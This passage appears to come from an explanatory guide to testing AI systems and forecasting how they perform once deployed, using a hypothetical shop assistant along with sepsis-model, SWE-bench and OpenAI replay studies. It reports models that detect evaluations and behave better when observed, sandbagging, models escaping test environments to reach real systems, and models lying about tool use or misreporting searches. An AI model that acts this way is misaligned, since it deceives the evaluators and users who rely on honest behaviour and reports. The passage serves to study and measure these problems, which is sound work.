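Suppose the assistant gets 60 of the 500 questions wrong. The programmer switches off the filter, in the test environment only, and 10 of the 60 answers become correct. She then gives the model the correct passage by hand, and another 35 become correct, so those errors come from the search or the documents. The other 15 probably come from the model or the standing instructions. She repeats each test to make sure the answers didn't change by chance.

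To try a new version of a component, she swaps it in while keeping the rest fixed, and compares the results question by question with the paired test she used for the hosted model. This can miss a fault that needs two changes. Here are invented results for a new gateway that sends manual pages to the filter, and a new filter that is stricter about injuries:

| Wrong answers out of 500 | Old filter | New filter |
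|---|---|---|
| Old gateway | 60 | 61 |
| New gateway | 62 | 95 |

Each update looks harmless when she tests it alone. If their effects added up, the two together would give about 63 wrong answers. They give 95, so the other 32 come from the interaction between the updates.

### Injecting faults

In a fault-injection test, the programmer makes a component fail on purpose. She might delay the filter's response until the gateway times out, or put last year's returns policy among the retrieved passages. The manager decides beforehand what the system should do. If the filter doesn't respond, for example, the gateway can either block the message or let it through unchecked, and many deployers find out which theirs does only during an outage.

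Kraishan tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty run. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3 per cent of the time. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so only 58.8 per cent of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of cases where the call had worked. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. The tasks were simulated, and another model judged whether the agent had noticed a problem. Its judgements matched a human's on 85.9 per cent of a sample.

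Using a larger model may not make a system more robust to tool failures. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that the larger of two related models kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one when tools failed. The way the surrounding software handled errors seemed to matter more than model size.

The mix of faults used in a test can also make a system look more reliable than it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a protocol in which 90 per cent of the injected faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, all of which are easy to detect. The shop should report results separately for wrong or outdated documents, which may not trigger an error.

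*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool for checking whether a repair to an agent works. It records every tool response in a normal run, then replays them with one changed to introduce a fault. The developer applies a repair and runs the same fault again. With automatic retries, the weakest of five agents went from passing three in ten timeout cases to passing all ten. With outdated data, it passed only three or four in ten whatever the repair, because asking again returns the same old data. In one case, the agents had to give India's current population but received the 2011 census figure, clearly labelled with its year. Three of the five presented it as current. A date on the page may therefore not be enough to stop the shop's assistant from using an old policy.

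When the programmer injects faults at random, she should set the rate per step and remember that longer tasks tend to have more faults. At 10 per cent per step, a five-step task has a 41 per cent chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.9⁵). When comparing two versions of a component, she can also use the same schedule of faults for both, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does, so that neither version gets an easier test.

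### Five steps that each work 98 per cent of the time

A good reply from the assistant takes five steps. The filter admits the message, the search finds the right passage, the model answers correctly, the filter admits the reply and the gateway delivers it. If each step works 98 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all five work with probability

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

So almost one customer message in ten goes wrong, although every component has an excellent score.

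The result may be worse if the 98 per cent comes from tests on clean inputs, because in the assembled system each step after the first works on what earlier steps produced. If the last four steps succeed only 95 per cent of the time on those outputs, the whole system succeeds about 80 per cent of the time (0.98 × 0.95⁴).

Shared causes of failure also break the independence assumption, but here they raise the total. Suppose the rented server is down 1 per cent of the time and stops all five steps at once. For each step to work 98 per cent of the time overall, it must work about 98.99 per cent of the time when the server is up. All five then work with probability 0.99 × 0.9899⁵, or about 94 per cent. More messages get through because several failures now fall on the same message. Depending on how much the failures overlap, the total can be anything from 90 to 98 per cent. But the outage leaves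 every customer without an answer at the same time, which may be worse for the shop than scattered errors.

Failures with a shared cause weaken backups the most. Suppose the shop adds a second filter, and each filter misses 2 per cent of harmful messages. If the misses are independent, 0.04 per cent of harmful messages get past both filters. If a shared weakness makes both filters miss the same 1 per cent, and their other misses are independent, about 1.01 per cent get past both, or 25 times as many.

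Buying the second filter from another company may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' wrong answers match more often if the models share a developer or architecture, and that more accurate models also make more similar errors. Neither study tested safety filters, so the shop should run the same harmful messages through both of its filters and count how many get past both. It should also ask each supplier which model the filter is built on, a detail still missing from the shop's list of components.

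### Choosing combinations

Two faults together can cause a failure that neither would cause alone. In September 2026, one company's LiteLLM gateways repeatedly ran out of memory and stopped. LiteLLM traced this to two simultaneous faults. The model provider kept failing, so the gateway kept retrying, and a separate data store was unreachable, so the gateway logged its full record of the failed attempts. A programming error made that record roughly double in size with every retry, and one process grew to 61 gigabytes. A test that simulated only the provider failure or only the data store outage would probably have passed.

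Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten settings with two values each give 1,024 configurations. A covering array is a smaller set of configurations that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or for any three or more if the tester wants stronger coverage. According to *FairSense* (2025), 12 configurations are enough to cover all pairs of ten such settings. With three settings, four configurations are enough instead of eight:

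| Configuration | Gateway | Filter | Passages per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | 5 |
| 2 | Old | New | 10 |
| 3 | New | Old | 10 |
| 4 | New | New | 5 |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of values. At half a cent per reply, asking the 500 questions in 12 configurations costs $30. Asking them in all 1,024 would cost $2,560, and someone would have to grade 512,000 replies.

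Testing pairs is a sensible start because NIST found, across a range of applications, that one or two factors cause most software failures. NIST (2016) reported that no known failure had involved more than six. But NIST warns against stopping at pairs, since many failures need three or more conditions. The four configurations above, for instance, never combine the new gateway, the new filter and ten passages. The limit of six may not apply to language models, which can fail on one run and succeed on the next in the same configuration.

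The programmer leaves out combinations that can't occur, such as the old gateway with a filter setting it doesn't support. If she can't run all the rest, she starts with the configuration that customers will get, then runs those that pair a new component with one that reads its output. After each later change, she reruns the end-to-end questions and long conversations, then the combinations and injected faults that involve the changed component. If the gateway changes, she reruns nearly everything, because every message passes through it.

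## Why results in the test environment differ from operation

Suppose the finished assistant answers 90 per cent of the shop's 500 private questions correctly. On launch day, the share of customers who get a correct answer may be quite different, even though the model, filter, gateway and documents are the same as in the test. NIST's report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same warning as the 2023 framework, that controlled tests can't account for real use. The shop's manager needs to know what is causing a difference, because adding test questions won't help if the problem is that customers leave out important details.

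### Different inputs and outcomes

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or outcomes in a test and those the system meets in operation. Let *x* be an input, such as a customer's message, and *y* the correct answer or category for it. Statisticians name the kinds of shift after the part of this relationship that changes:

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the shop |
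|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input *x* is | The correct *y* for a given *x* | Customers misspell words and paste in whole emails, which staff never did |
| Label shift | How common each outcome *y* is | What the inputs look like for a given *y* | Half the messages in the filter's test set are harmful, but only one in 200 live ones |
| Concept shift | The correct *y* for a given *x* | Often the inputs themselves | The returns deadline falls from 60 days to 30, so the old answer is now wrong |

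The programmer can detect covariate shift without grading any replies. She mixes test questions with live messages and trains a simple program to tell them apart. If it does much better than chance, the inputs differ, though perhaps in a way that doesn't affect the answers. To detect label shift, staff label a random sample of live messages and compare the share in each category with the shares in the test set. Concept shift is the hardest to notice because customers may ask the same questions as before, so someone has to check whether the reference answers are still right.

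### A purchased model for predicting sepsis

One well-documented example of these shifts involves a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model comes from Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records. It scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

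*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63 on these hospitalisations, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and other data from the company, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

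At the threshold the hospital used, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model flagged 33 per cent of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left alone 83 per cent of the others (its specificity). Only 12 per cent of alerts were right. This last figure depends heavily on how common sepsis is. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *π* the share of patients with sepsis, the share of alerts that are right is

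*sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*))

In an imaginary test set where half the patients have sepsis, this gives

0.33 × 0.5 / (0.33 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.5) = 0.66

When 7 per cent of patients have it, the same model gives

0.33 × 0.07 / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) ≈ 0.13

So about 66 per cent of alerts would be right in the balanced set and about 13 per cent in the hospital, even though the model works the same way in both. Using the hospital's exact rate of 6.6 per cent (2,552 cases) gives the 12 per cent that the researchers observed. The shop's safety filter has the same problem because few of the messages it checks are harmful.

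The rarity of sepsis doesn't explain the low AUC, so something else must have differed between Epic's analysis and the hospital's. Under pure label shift, patients with sepsis look the same as those in the vendor's data, and so do patients without it. The distribution of scores within each group is therefore unchanged, and the AUC, sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

One difference was the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team acknowledges that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, and the two sides disagreed about when it begins. Differing definitions have the same effect on an evaluation as concept shift, since the same patient record can count as sepsis under one and not the other. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A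 doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by following the doctor, even though its warning is then of little use.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same product. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies. The lowest is slightly worse than guessing, and the highest matches the top of Epic's own range.

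Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained it to predict sepsis under a clinical definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had fine-tuned it. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model flags 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

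| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, with AUCs close to the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than at Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. Alert thresholds also don't transfer between sites. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases.

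Because of the vendor's instructions, the test also excluded some patients who are present in operation. Epic advises against using early scores for patients who have had no blood count in their first hour, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. The hospital had no reliable prediction for them, which the AUC of 0.82 doesn't reflect.

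An alert can also increase its own measured accuracy. The study counted sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates changed little after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small here. It could be larger in a hospital that had no alerts before.

A buyer can use these measures to narrow down the cause. If the AUC at its own site matches the vendor's but a much larger share of alerts is false, the likely reason is a lower base rate. If the AUC itself is lower, the buyer should compare patients, definitions and timing with the vendor's.

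### Users who aren't testers

Even if the shop's test questions cover the right subjects, staff, who know which details the assistant needs, may ask them differently from customers. A study led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford (preprint 2025, later published in *Nature Medicine*) measured how much this matters for medical advice.

The researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They then recruited 1,298 people in Britain, gave them scenarios with symptoms and medical history, and asked what the condition might be and what to do next. Some participants, chosen at random, used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) gives the main figures:

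| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | No worse than people using a model | No worse than people using a model |

The models could identify the conditions, but accuracy fell by 60 percentage points when a person had to describe the symptoms and interpret the reply. Accuracy in choosing an action fell less, by about 12 points, mainly because the models weren't very good at that to begin with.

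CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half the mistakes appeared to come from the users. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency, and the model suggested indigestion when the full scenario pointed to gallstones. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people had the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain, but the model sent the one who described the "worst headache ever" to hospital and told the one who described a "terrible" headache to lie down in a dark room. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that replies often mixed good and bad advice, which participants struggled to tell apart.

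The team also compared these results with standard tests that involve no real people, such as exam questions and simulated patients played by another language model. Good results in these tests did not carry over to real people. This is a problem for deployers because simulated users are much cheaper than real ones. A simulated patient may be better than a real person at passing on the full scenario because it has it in its instructions.

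The participants described invented illnesses, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that they might talk differently about their own. The models are also old. OpenAI told reporters that it had retired its model used in the study and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That should help with missing details, but the figure comes from OpenAI and doesn't show that patients now make better decisions.

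To find out how much missing details matter, shop staff can take a sample of customers' first messages, such as "its leaking can i send it back", fill in what is missing, and give the assistant both versions. If it does well on the completed messages and badly on the originals, the shop should probably have it ask customers more questions.

### Passing the test without meeting the need

A test's criterion for success is also often easier to meet than the standards of the people who use the result. The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified accepts a repair if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads the proposed change and decides whether to include it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared these two ways of judging repairs.

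In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main adds it to the project.) The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, so some rejections reflect taste, changing standards or chance. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. This adjustment reduced the average gap between benchmark score and acceptance rate by nearly a third, from 35 percentage points to 24.

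METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything the automated tests reject. It checked this on 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected a valid repair. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject valid repairs, though it examined problems that models kept failing. If valid repairs fail the tests more often than METR assumed, the true gap is smaller. METR's study also covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and its newest model is from 2025. METR stresses that it hasn't found a limit to what the models can do, because each had one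 attempt without feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

The shop can make the same mistake if its staff mark a reply as correct because it gives the 30-day deadline. A customer returning a leaking kettle still has to telephone if the reply doesn't tell her where to send it. A sign of this problem is that people reject, redo or follow up work that passed the test. As in METR's study, the shop needs a human baseline, because some customers also telephone after a good answer from staff.

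### Models that recognise a test

The causes described so far apply whether or not the model notices that it is being tested. A model's ability to notice this is called evaluation awareness. It makes a test result misleading only if the model then behaves differently, so evaluators need separate evidence that the model recognises the test and that it changes its behaviour as a result.

There is strong evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Among the closed models, each company's newest model did best. In an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' tasks, but they used different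 records and questions, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show whether models have improved.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly. The scores also depend on details that have little to do with testing. For example, every model rated records written by one particular Claude model as most like real use.

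Some of what looks like awareness of being tested is recognition of the test's format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 smaller open-weight models, and 24 were better than chance at telling tests from real requests. The best reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best AUC fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance. For the shop, this suggests that 500 questions are easy to recognise as a test partly because they are neatly written.

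A model's output is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluation in up to a third of some test runs. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that each of six open-weight models had an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which replies did.

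The measured rate of awareness also depends on whether evaluators read a model's full reasoning or a summary, which is often all that suppliers show customers. In one experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness in 5.1 per cent of the full reasoning texts but only 2.6 per cent of the summaries.

The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and varied only the framing. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests. When the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the reply, they complied with 13.2 per cent, which fits the worry that models behave better when observed. But when the prompt described the situation as real, compliance fell further, to 12.2 per cent. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing,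 21 showed a statistically significant change.

These results show that framing affects safety behaviour, but not that recognising a test caused each change. The researchers compared their measures of awareness across models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant, so a model that is good at spotting tests doesn't necessarily change its behaviour in them. The best evidence of a causal link comes from experiments that Li and colleagues cite, in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signal changed safety-related behaviour.

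A little algebra shows why a test score alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the shop's tests. It refuses improper discounts at rate *a* when it believes it is in a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't. The test measures

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

In operation the model mistakes only a small share *r*′ of real conversations for tests, so the shop gets

*r*′*a* + (1 − *r*′)*b*

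For example, a model might conclude that it is being tested in 80 per cent of test cases and 10 per cent of cases in operation. If it refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests when it thinks it is being tested and 90 per cent otherwise, it refuses 97.2 per cent in the test and 90.9 per cent in operation. Failures are then about three times as common in operation as in the test. A model that refused 97.2 per cent of harmful requests in both situations would get the same test score, but its refusal rate would be the same in operation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) states the general result that ordinary evaluation scores can't identify how far behaviour in tests and in deployment diverge.

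The evaluator needs to compare results on the original test messages with results on versions that staff have rewritten to look like real ones while asking for the same thing. If the results change, that is a warning sign. Another is that the model mentions testing in its reasoning, though the absence of such remarks proves little. Heidari and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator no longer trusted the results.

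### Test environments that were not closed

Evaluators themselves are sometimes wrong about where the test environment ends. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real systems. Outside contractors ran some of these test environments.

| | What the evaluators assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The environment was closed off from the outside world | The models could get out of it |
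| Targets | Any system the model reached was part of the exercise | Some belonged to real organisations |
| Consequences | A harmful action would count only as a test result | It could affect people outside the test |

The other two assumptions depend on the one about the boundary. If the model can get out of the test environment, the evaluation can cause the damage it was meant to prevent. The score also becomes doubtful, because the model may find help it wouldn't have in the intended task, or work on something the graders never planned to measure.

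Such a failure also makes the model's behaviour harder to interpret. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. If the simulation is connected to real systems, that conclusion is false and the harm is real. But the evaluator can't be sure that the model would have done the same in ordinary operation, when nothing suggested a simulation.

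A contractor's test environment is also a third-party component, so a developer that takes the contractor's word that it is closed is in the same position as the shop reading a supplier's report. The shop could easily have the same problem on a smaller scale if its test assistant were connected to the live payment system and issued real refunds to staff playing angry customers. Any trace of a test outside its environment, such as an unexplained payment, a message to a real address or a connection that nobody can account for, suggests that the environment is not closed. Finding none is reassuring only if the shop keeps records both inside and outside the test environment.

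### How the causes combine, and when a test understates performance

In operation these causes act together, and one can make another worse. A product recall, for example, changes what customers ask about and brings in worried people who leave out the model number. If the manager measured each effect separately and added them up, she could get the total wrong, just as she could by testing two updates one at a time.

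A system can also perform better in operation than in testing. Epic's second sepsis model did better at Emory and MetroHealth than Epic had reported. The researchers suggest that sepsis which begins before admission is easier to predict, and those two sites had more of it. A test with many difficult cases will understate performance in places where most cases are easy.

Tests can also give a system less help than it will have in use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores rose significantly when Epoch AI improved its harness and test environments and changed the limits on text in February 2026. The models in METR's study might have satisfied more maintainers if they had been able to revise their work. A customer who gets an unclear answer can ask again, which a test with single questions doesn't allow. A model that recognises a test of its abilities may also deliberately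 do badly, known as sandbagging, so a low score isn't always a safe upper limit on what it can do.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out and make a poor test look accurate. Suppose the assistant answers 98 per cent of easy questions correctly and 80 per cent of hard ones. The manager's test has equal numbers of each, so the assistant scores 89 per cent. Only a fifth of live questions are hard, which would by itself raise the figure to 94.4 per cent. But 6 per cent of customers, whatever they ask about, leave out a detail that the assistant needs, and it answers them wrongly. The live result is 0.944 × 0.94, or about 89 per cent.

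The manager sees the same accuracy in the test and in operation, and concludes that her test predicts operation well. After the toaster recall, half the live questions are hard, and accuracy falls to 0.89 × 0.94, or about 84 per cent. The mix of questions now matches her test, but the test result is 5 points too high because the test never included customers who leave out information.

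## Estimating performance in operation before full release

The shop's manager learned that her test was flawed only when a recall changed the questions. She can get an earlier warning by estimating live performance in several ways before all customers have access. The methods below are listed roughly in order of increasing risk and realism.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Data and consent |
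|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting old test results | The effect of a different mix of cases | Kinds of case missing from the test | Counts of live cases; hardly any personal data |
| Replaying past messages | Replies to real wording | How customers react to those replies | Stored messages, and permission to test with them and send them to suppliers |
| Simulated users | Faults in long conversations | How often real customers meet those faults | None, if the customers are invented |
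| Shadow deployment | Current questions, speed and cost under real load | Reactions to the assistant's replies | Live messages, and a privacy notice that covers the extra use |
| Supervised trial | Reactions to replies that staff have approved | Results without staff | Live messages and staff corrections; customers should know that software drafts replies |
| Staged release | Real outcomes for some customers | Rare, slow or unmeasured harm | Outcomes such as repeat calls; customers should know they are using AI and be able to reach a person |

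### Reweighting old test results

Suppose staff sort 400 test questions into 360 routine and 40 difficult ones. The assistant gets 342 of the routine questions right (95 per cent) and 28 of the difficult ones (70 per cent). Its overall accuracy is the accuracy in each group multiplied by that group's share:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.925

Staff then apply the same sorting rule to a random sample of customers' emails and find that 40 per cent are difficult. With that mix, the expected accuracy is

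0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.85

This estimate assumes accuracy within each group stays the same in operation. If customers' difficult questions are harder than those in the test, and the assistant gets only 60 per cent of them right, overall accuracy is 81 per cent. The manager could use narrower groups, such as warranty questions about discontinued products, but each would contain few test questions.

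Reweighting also increases uncertainty, because the result depends more on the 40 difficult questions. The 95 per cent interval is about ±2.5 points for the original score and ±5.8 for the reweighted one. If the test had 160 difficult questions and 240 routine ones, the interval around the reweighted score of 85 per cent would shrink to ±3.3 points.

### Replaying past conversations

The shop has a year of customer emails with staff replies. The programmer can remove the replies, have the assistant write its own, and grade those. AI developers do the same with stored chats, but the results predict live performance only if the sample is representative. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports results on "Production Benchmarks" made from real conversations. OpenAI chose cases its models had handled badly, so it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

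OpenAI researchers also wrote about evaluations built from production conversations that month. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues followed up in June 2026 with *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which compared forecasts of a model's behaviour with its behaviour after release. They picked users' messages at random from conversations with an older model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then checked real conversations with the new model in the same way after release.

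These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

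OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts from simulated deployment were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's deliberately hard prompts. But a developer can't know which frequencies changed that much until after release. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

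The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

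They registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before looking at the live results, they replaced those forecasts with ones from an improved replay system. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made their method look worse. The forecasts are therefore fairly good evidence, but not a pure test of what OpenAI could have predicted before release.

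Replay also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and almost 100 per cent of conventional tests.

The method is less suited to systems that use tools, because a tool's results can change. If a customer asked in March where her parcel was, the order database will give a different answer in June. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools for 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When the imitating model could draw on the original session, the code from that date and past tool results, a model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent. The shop can avoid much of this work by saving the order status with each message.

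Consent affects which users the results describe. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to improve models with their data, and it excluded business customers and temporary chats. A deployer with no stored messages can try public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of older chats, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. However, the shop would learn little about kettles from WildChat.

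### Forecasting failures too rare to see

OpenAI doesn't expect its replay experiments to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. A test with no failures gives only the 3/*n* limit on the failure rate, because it counts near misses the same as safe replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to estimate how bad the worst message in a much larger set would be.

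For each test message, they measure the probability *p* that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour, such as offering an improper discount. The quantity they extrapolate is *Q*(*n*), the value of *p* that only one message in *n* reaches. The steps are:

1. Estimate *p* for every message, either from the model's own probabilities for a particular text or by generating many replies.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
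3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate *S*, the share of messages that score higher.
4. Fit the straight line ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, and extend it to *S* = 1/*n*. The forecast score is −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability.

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, gives conditions under which the top scores follow such a line. On the line, every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages and the factor is 0.75:

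| One message in | −ln *p* | Chance that a reply offers the discount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.10% | Test |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The worst message in 100,000 would therefore work about once in 50 tries. A customer who found it could repeat it or post it online.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.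 The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The method fails if the line bends beyond the tested range, or if live messages include a kind that the test lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on WildChat messages marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models, by a factor of about 60 in an example chosen to illustrate a large error. Jones and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't adapt and that test and live messages come from the same source.

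The programmer can refit the line with the top five or top 20 scores and distrust the forecast if it changes a lot. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a similar check for a related method, and a test of how well the curve fits. She also needs many replies per message to measure small probabilities. At half a cent per reply, 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 messages would cost $5,000, though she could stop early on messages that are clearly not among the worst.

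Access to the model's weights could reduce the number of replies an evaluator needs to sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a copy of the model towards harmful replies, then reweighting the results to estimate how often the original produces them. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures can itself be dangerous, even in a test.

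### Simulated users, shadow deployment and supervised trials

Replay has to stop after the assistant's first reply, because the customer's next recorded message was a response to a member of staff. To test a whole conversation, the programmer can have another language model play the customer. She gives it a goal, such as returning a used kettle without a receipt, and tells it to mention the order number only if asked. The test may show that the assistant forgets the kettle's model by the eighth message. But the Oxford study of medical advice found that good results with simulated patients didn't carry over to people, so she shouldn't use the failure rate in these tests to forecast the rate with real customers.

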